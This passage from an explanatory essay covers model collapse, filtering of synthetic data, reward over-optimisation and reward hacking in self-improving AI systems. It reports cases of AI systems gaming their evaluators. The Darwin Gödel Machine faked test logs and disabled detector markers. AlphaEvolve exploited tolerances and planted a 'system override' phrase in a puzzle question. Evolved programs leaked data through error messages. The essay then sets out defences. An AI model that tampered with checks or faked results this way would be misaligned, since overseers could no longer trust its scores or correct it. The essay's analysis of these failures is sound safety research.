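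The Guide's scores are intrinsic, since they come from a copy of the model, but its standards came partly from people. Bailey and colleagues read theorems from a long trial run, identified their flaws and instructed the Guide to give lower scores to theorems with those flaws. The targets also came from existing collections of mathematics problems. Lean checked whether proofs were valid, but much of the information about which theorems were useful came from people.

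### How copying loses variety

Self-play involves some selection, but in a simpler loop, developers train each new model on whatever the previous one produced. They can do this by accident when they collect training text from a web that already contains AI output. Repeating this can cause *model collapse*, the loss of variety and accuracy mentioned earlier.

A *normal distribution*, the familiar bell curve, shows how this works. It has a mean μ and a variance σ², which measures how spread out the values are. Suppose a model draws n samples from the curve and fits a new one by *maximum likelihood*, which chooses the mean and variance that make the samples most probable:

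μ′ = (x₁ + … + xₙ) / n

σ′² = [ (x₁ − μ′)² + … + (xₙ − μ′)² ] / n.

Samples lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true mean, so the new variance tends to be too small. On average it is

E[σ′²] = (1 − 1/n) σ².

If each model fits its curve to n samples from the previous model, the expected variance is multiplied by (n − 1)/n each generation. With 100 samples, each generation keeps 99% of the variance on average, so about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) remains after 100 generations.

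That average is higher than the typical result because a few lucky runs keep most of their variance. About half of the runs would keep less than 13%.

The mean also drifts. If the original curve describes people's heights, with a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm, the mean will typically be off by about 8 cm after 100 generations. The final model will describe a narrow range of heights around the wrong average.

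Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported a similar effect in language models in 2024. They trained a small model on Wikipedia articles, used its output to train the next model, and repeated the process. Unusual content tended to disappear first, and later generations increasingly produced nonsense. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The decline was much smaller when each generation also trained on 10% of the original data.

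### Keeping the original data

In the most severe version of this experiment, each generation's output replaces all earlier data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) found that models did not collapse when developers kept the original data and added each generation's output to it.

Errors accumulate when each model trains only on samples from the previous one. Suppose the variance σ² is known and each model estimates only the mean, using n new samples. Each generation adds an error with variance σ²/n, so the total error has variance kσ²/n after k generations. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes this as a general problem, in which errors grow without limit if every generation uses the same number of samples.

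When the data accumulate, the samples from generation k make up only 1/k of the total. Their error therefore has 1/k of the effect, and adds only 1/k² as much variance. The total is

(σ²/n) (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²),

which never exceeds 1.64σ²/n. After 100 generations, replacing the data gives an error variance 100 times that of the first model, while accumulating it gives one about 1.6 times as large.

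By then only 1% of the data is real, but the models avoid the degradation Zenil predicted because the training set keeps growing, so each generation adds less error than the one before.

*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) reports that accumulation also prevented collapse in experiments with language models and diffusion models, a type of model often used to generate images. But in the example above, even the models trained on accumulated data never become more accurate than the first one. Keeping old data preserves what a system has learned but is not enough to improve the system.

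### Filtering what goes back in

Filtering recycled data can make it useful for improving a model. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a small network to calculate eigenvalues, a set of numbers that characterise a matrix. After training on 200,000 correct examples, the network came within 1% of the correct answer on 20.2% of problems. It then generated up to 10 million examples to train a new network.

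Without filtering, the new network did worse than the original, even with 50 times as many examples. When a program kept only answers within 1% of the truth, accuracy nearly doubled. A filter that kept all the good answers could also let through about half of the bad ones, and the new network would still do better than the original.

Feng and colleagues also proved how good a filter must be in a simplified task with two possible labels and unlimited data. Let w be the share of labels that are wrong, and let t and f again be the rates at which the filter accepts correct and wrong ones. Training succeeds if

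w < t / (t + f),

which means that correct labels outnumber wrong ones among those the filter keeps. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.5, the limit is 64%, so training can succeed even if most of the original labels are wrong. Above the limit, the new model learns the opposite of the truth.

The network could not do this filtering itself. When it generated 50 candidate answers to each problem, at least one was within 1% of the truth on 60.4% of problems. The answer to which it assigned the highest probability was that accurate on only 19.2% of problems, slightly fewer than when it generated a single answer.

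Self-selection worked in a second experiment, on news summaries. Feng and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model on an eighth of a collection of human-written summaries, then used it to summarise all the articles. Training on the summaries to which it assigned the highest probability produced a better model than the original. But the extra articles added outside information, and the selection probably favoured examples that were easy to learn from. A Llama 3 model wrote better summaries than Llama 2 but was little better than chance at choosing among Llama 2's summaries, so being good at a task doesn't necessarily make a model good at filtering another model's work.

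Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about self-selection in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*. They prove that errors grow exponentially over generations without enough real data, but that a model can prevent this by filtering its output according to its own confidence. The guarantee holds only under certain conditions, and confidence was a poor guide in the eigenvalue experiment. The guarantee also concerns only stability, so a model that avoids collapse has not necessarily learned anything new.

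An outside verifier can add information by filtering a model's training data, but the model also inherits the verifier's mistakes. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) proves that in linear regression (fitting a straight-line relationship to data), repeated filtering moves a model towards the verifier's standard. Suppose people's average height is 170 cm but the verifier's standard is centred on 172. A model that starts with an estimate of 180 will improve as it approaches 172, but one that starts at 170 will get worse.

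Filtering can also reduce variety if the verifier is based on too narrow a sample of data. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) examines verifiers that each have access to only a small, unrepresentative part of the data, as might happen when hospitals can't share records. A hospital that has never treated a rare disease might reject accurate synthetic records of it in every round, until the model stops producing them.

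## When the system exploits its evaluator

A hospital's filter that rejects accurate records of a rare disease does harm by accident. Selection can also steer a system towards an evaluator's mistakes, because it keeps any attempt that scores well, including one that exploits a flaw in the scoring.

Suppose a script tests the sorting function, and the computer records a pass if the script ends without an error. A program that ends the script without an error before the first test will pass without sorting anything. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a study of reward hacking, gives this trick as one example. Reward hacking is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

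### Why more search finds more flaws

Suppose that out of 10,000 attempts at a hard problem, one is correct, ten use a trick that fools the tests, and the rest fail. The tests accept every correct attempt and only 0.1% of the wrong ones, giving them a Youden's index of 0.999. Yet 10 of the 11 attempts that pass are tricks. If the model learns to reproduce that mix, every attempt in the next round passes. The index is then zero because the tests accept correct and wrong attempts alike, so further rounds can't remove the trick.

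The threshold that Rad and colleagues proved assumes fixed error rates. Here, training eliminated the wrong attempts that the tests could catch, which raised the share of wrong attempts that the tests accepted from 0.1% to 100%. An evaluator's accuracy before training can therefore be a poor predictor of its accuracy later.

The same trick would hardly matter on an easy problem. If 30% of attempts were correct, the trick would account for only 0.3% of those that passed. Reward hacking is most dangerous where cheating is easier than doing the task. More search also makes even rare tricks likely to appear. A trick that occurs once in a million attempts has a 0.1% chance of appearing in a thousand attempts, but it is almost certain to appear in ten million.

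### The over-optimisation curve

A learned reward model has many small flaws, so its score can gradually diverge from true quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this divergence in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of people and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. This model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of those comparisons.

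The researchers then optimised a language model against the smaller reward models. One method was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n*, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new policy and the original one. For best-of-n, that divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score R, relative to the original model, followed these curves:

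best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constant α describes the early gains, and β describes how strongly further optimisation reduces them. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n, and the measured score rises by 1.2 for each unit of d.

| Answers to choose from | d | Measured score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| 147 | 2 | 2.4 | 1.00 |
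| 22,000 | 3 | 3.6 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 4.8 | 0 |

The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), which is 2 here. Beyond that point the measured score keeps rising while the gold score falls, and at d = 4 the selected answers are no better than the original model's. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then found that it predicted the results for up to 60,000.

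Random noise in the reward model can't explain the fall. If the measured score is the sum of the true score and independent noise, and those two follow bell curves with the same variance, an answer that measures 2 points above average has an expected true score 1 point above average, so picking a higher measured score still helps. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped being useful.

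A penalty for moving away from the original policy, like the one used to train InstructGPT, did not improve this trade-off. In these experiments it had much the same effect as stopping training earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend on the training settings.

Similar curves appear even without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, with GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality.

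More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much more optimisation extra feedback can support. They used a 70-billion-weight model as the gold standard and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best attainable gain grew roughly in proportion to

√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the divergence. Optimisation resembles picking the largest of many random numbers. The largest of a thousand draws from a bell curve is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above average, and the largest of a million is only 4.9 above. Comparisons also give no information about answers outside the range they cover, so raising K without raising M eventually stops helping.

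Improvement therefore grows slowly with extra feedback. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √ln M by only 40%. The √ln M curve fitted the experiments closely, but ln M fitted almost as well. Nobody has yet tested the law with human judgements.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine defeated a detector

An agent that can edit its own software may also be able to interfere with the measurement of its performance. The language model in the Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without using the tool. Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, reports in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the model wrote a fake log of passing tests. The log stayed in the agent's context, so the agent later treated its code as tested.

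Zhang and colleagues gave the system the goal of eliminating these false reports. The harness recorded special markers whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. It could earn up to 1 point per task for avoiding fake calls, and up to 2 if it also used tools every time it called the model. Its score was the average across the three tasks.

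In 150 rounds, one agent reached 1.67 without cheating. Its lineage had tried fixes such as deleting a reported result when no tool had run. Another agent scored a perfect 2.0 after two modifications, but it had stopped recording the markers the detector relied on, although its instructions told it not to change them. The detector then found nothing, even though the problem remained. A loop that kept only the highest-scoring agent would have chosen this one.

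The researchers caught the cheating because the archive records every change to an agent's code. They had already hidden the detection functions from the agent because it cheated more often when it could see them. Hiding the functions did not protect the markers, because the agent could edit the code that produced them. Sakana AI acknowledges that preventing such cheating needs more work.

### Loopholes in mathematical problems

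AlphaEvolve can't edit its evaluator but still found ways to exploit it. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, by Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner, describes a "cheating phenomenon" in tests of the system on 67 problems.

One problem asks for a convex polygon in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. The first evaluator treated distances as equal if they differed by no more than a tiny rounding error. As Tao (2025) recounts in *math discovery at scale*, AlphaEvolve put many of the points in almost the same place, so that their distances counted as equal. The trick is easy to see by looking at the polygon, but it does not show in the score.

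The published evaluator divides the error in the distances by the square of the polygon's shortest side, so crowding the points together makes the score worse. With that change, AlphaEvolve found polygons where every corner had three others at the same distance from it, but none with four.

The researchers closed other loopholes in advance. The moving sofa problem asks for the largest shape that can slide around a corner in a corridor. An evaluator that checks the sofa's position only at certain moments would miss the sofa passing through a wall between those moments. The researchers' evaluator counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. AlphaEvolve then rediscovered the best known sofa and found new designs for a three-dimensional version.

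Using a language model inside the task created a different weakness. According to a passage from the paper that a reader quotes under Tao's post, AlphaEvolve's winning question in a logic puzzle contained a "critical system override" requiring the model playing a character to tell the truth. The question earned a perfect score without solving the puzzle as a logician would.

Despite the exploits, AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known result on 23 of the 67 problems and matched it on 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Other users have had similar trouble. One user in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* found that AlphaEvolve had created a new kind of list and redefined its length. An AI critic that reviewed the evaluators before each search caught many common loopholes, but new ones still emerged.

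### Whether cheating spreads

A model that learns to cheat in training might also start behaving badly in other ways. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in training and the wider misbehaviour that followed.

One proposed remedy is to change what a model believes about reward hacking before it learns to hack. *Synthetic document finetuning* aims to do this by training the model on artificial documents that present certain claims as true. *Shallow Beliefs* finds that this training does not protect a model from emergent misalignment caused by reward hacking.

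Another remedy, *inoculation prompting*, changes the training instructions to invite the cheating. One prompt in *Shallow Beliefs* asks the model to exploit any flaw it finds and explains that this will help developers test their training environments. This is meant to teach the model to cheat when asked, rather than in general.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) tested models on number puzzles in which they could rewrite the file that checks their answers. When the prompt included a sentence hinting at this loophole, two Qwen models cheated on nearly 100% of the training problems. In testing without that sentence, the cheating almost disappeared.

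That is good evidence that instructions can contain the habit of cheating in small models on one kind of puzzle. However, a model learns little about solving the puzzle by cheating, so inoculation limits the side effects of a bad evaluator without restoring useful feedback.

### Comparing the defences

Repairing or supplementing the evaluator addresses the cause more directly. The main defences catch different failures:

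| Defence | What it catches | What can still get through | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | Tricks that work only on the tests used in the search | Flaws common to both sets of tests | Tasks that the search can't use |
| An evaluator the system can't edit | Changes to scoring code or records | Flaws in the scoring rule | Separate software and strict access controls |
| Several independent measures | Tricks that fool only one measure | Errors that the measures share | More computation for each attempt |
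| Refreshed tests | Leaked answers and tricks already discovered | Tricks nobody has found yet | Repeated work, and scores that are hard to compare over time |
| Human audits | Tricks that nobody anticipated | Tricks that look like good work | Experts' time |

*AIChilles* (2026) shows why held-out tests matter. It examined AI-evolved programs that assign AI models to graphics processors. One program did well on the benchmark by giving priority to large, demanding models. When the workload contained many small, demanding models, it could do worse than the simpler program a person had written. A varied held-out test would expose this, and the hidden scores in AIDE² served a similar purpose. But if the script that runs the sorting tests records a pass whenever a program quits early, it will do the same on hidden tests.

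The Darwin Gödel Machine's missing markers are the clearest argument for protecting evaluators from modification. Write protection would have prevented that exploit, but not AlphaEvolve's crowded polygon, which AlphaEvolve produced without changing the evaluator's code.

Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which combining several reward models reduced over-optimisation, although one study concluded that this did not eliminate reward hacking. A second check works better when it uses a different method. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes a search that used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. A separate program then converted the final solution to exact fractions and verified it, rounding only in the direction that made the claim harder to satisfy. An answer that exploited rounding errors would have failed.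 The strict check ran only at the end, so it did not slow down the search. Few fields outside mathematics have such a check.

People can refresh a learned evaluator by comparing the model's newest answers and training a new reward model on those comparisons. If reinforcement learning covers a distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model at each stage, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an extra gain of βd ln k. Going from one reward model to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four. This is a calculation, not an experimental result, and it assumes α and β stay the same.

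Tests for coding agents need a different kind of refresh, because an agent may find a published fix and copy it. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on training a language model, describes a "hack agent" that searched the training environments for leaks. The developers closed the leaks it found and reran it until it could find no exploit in any environment, though a stronger agent might still find one.

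Human audits can clear a system of suspicion as well as expose cheating. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) reports an audit of 90 runs of evolutionary code search and 13 earlier attempts. Error messages had revealed the evaluator's location in 120 of 131 failed evaluations, but no program used that information or reconstructed the hidden tests.

The audit found that two runs had used error messages to send information back to the model. In one of them, a program simulated about 150 rules on made-up data, then crashed on purpose and put the rankings in the error message. The rankings revealed nothing about the hidden tests, but few people would have thought to block this method in advance. An audit also needs someone who will act on its findings. OpenAI, for example, released its GPT-4o update even though some expert testers had doubts about it.

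These defences work best together. A sensible arrangement is to use low-compute automatic scoring throughout, reserve the strictest checks for the few attempts about to be kept, and have people read the most surprising successes, with particular suspicion of sudden perfect scores.

### Who controls the evaluator

Systems that tamper with their own scores are an old problem. Around 1983, a program called Eurisko, which evolved its own rules of thumb, produced a rule that gained the highest possible rating by taking credit for other rules' successes. The programmers fixed this by moving part of the code to where the rules could not change it.

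Modern systems use a similar division. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) explains that in AlphaEvolve, the simulation and the scoring stay fixed while the search changes only a marked block of code. Software must enforce this division, however. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes using OpenEvolve, an open-source relative of AlphaEvolve, to search for programs that decide what a language model should keep in its working memory. OpenEvolve marks the editable block, but its editing step did not enforce the limit, and its standard prompt did not mention it.

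The evaluator in that search also did not check that each program kept the permitted number of items. These gaps led to two cases of reward hacking. After the first, the researchers added the missing check, corrected the programs and reran them. After the second, they discarded the final program and reported an earlier one.

Deciding what an agent may access is harder when it improves its own harness, because it needs to study its failures. *Evo-Bench* (2026) lets such an agent read the expected answers and its validation scores, but write only to its harness and a workspace. A separate framework holds the scoring code, the list of tests and the count of rounds. Even so, one model, MiniMax M3, showed behaviour that evaded a cheating detector. Access controls block some ways to cheat, but an agent can still raise its score by cheating wherever a gap remains.

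In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the detection functions were hidden from the agent but relied on a record that the agent produced. Protection therefore has to cover everything the evaluator's result depends on, such as logs, test data and the clock that measures a program's speed. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring designs in which one part of the system can evaluate and halt the rest, and the agent can't modify that part.

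Locking the evaluator permanently would preserve its flaws. The mathematicians working with AlphaEvolve had to change their evaluator once they saw what it rewarded, so somebody needs the authority to make such changes. When an agent can edit its own code, deciding who holds that authority is a question of oversight as well as engineering. Chen and colleagues find that people still audit the results in most of the loops they surveyed. They consider the safety stakes highest in closed loops that also rewrite their own evaluators.

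An agent can still help, for example by reporting loopholes or proposing stricter tests. Similarly, the Red Queen Gödel Machine proposes new reviewers but cannot alter the labels used to choose between them. If an agent could approve changes to its own tests, its supervisors could no longer tell whether its score rose because its work had improved or because the tests had become easier.
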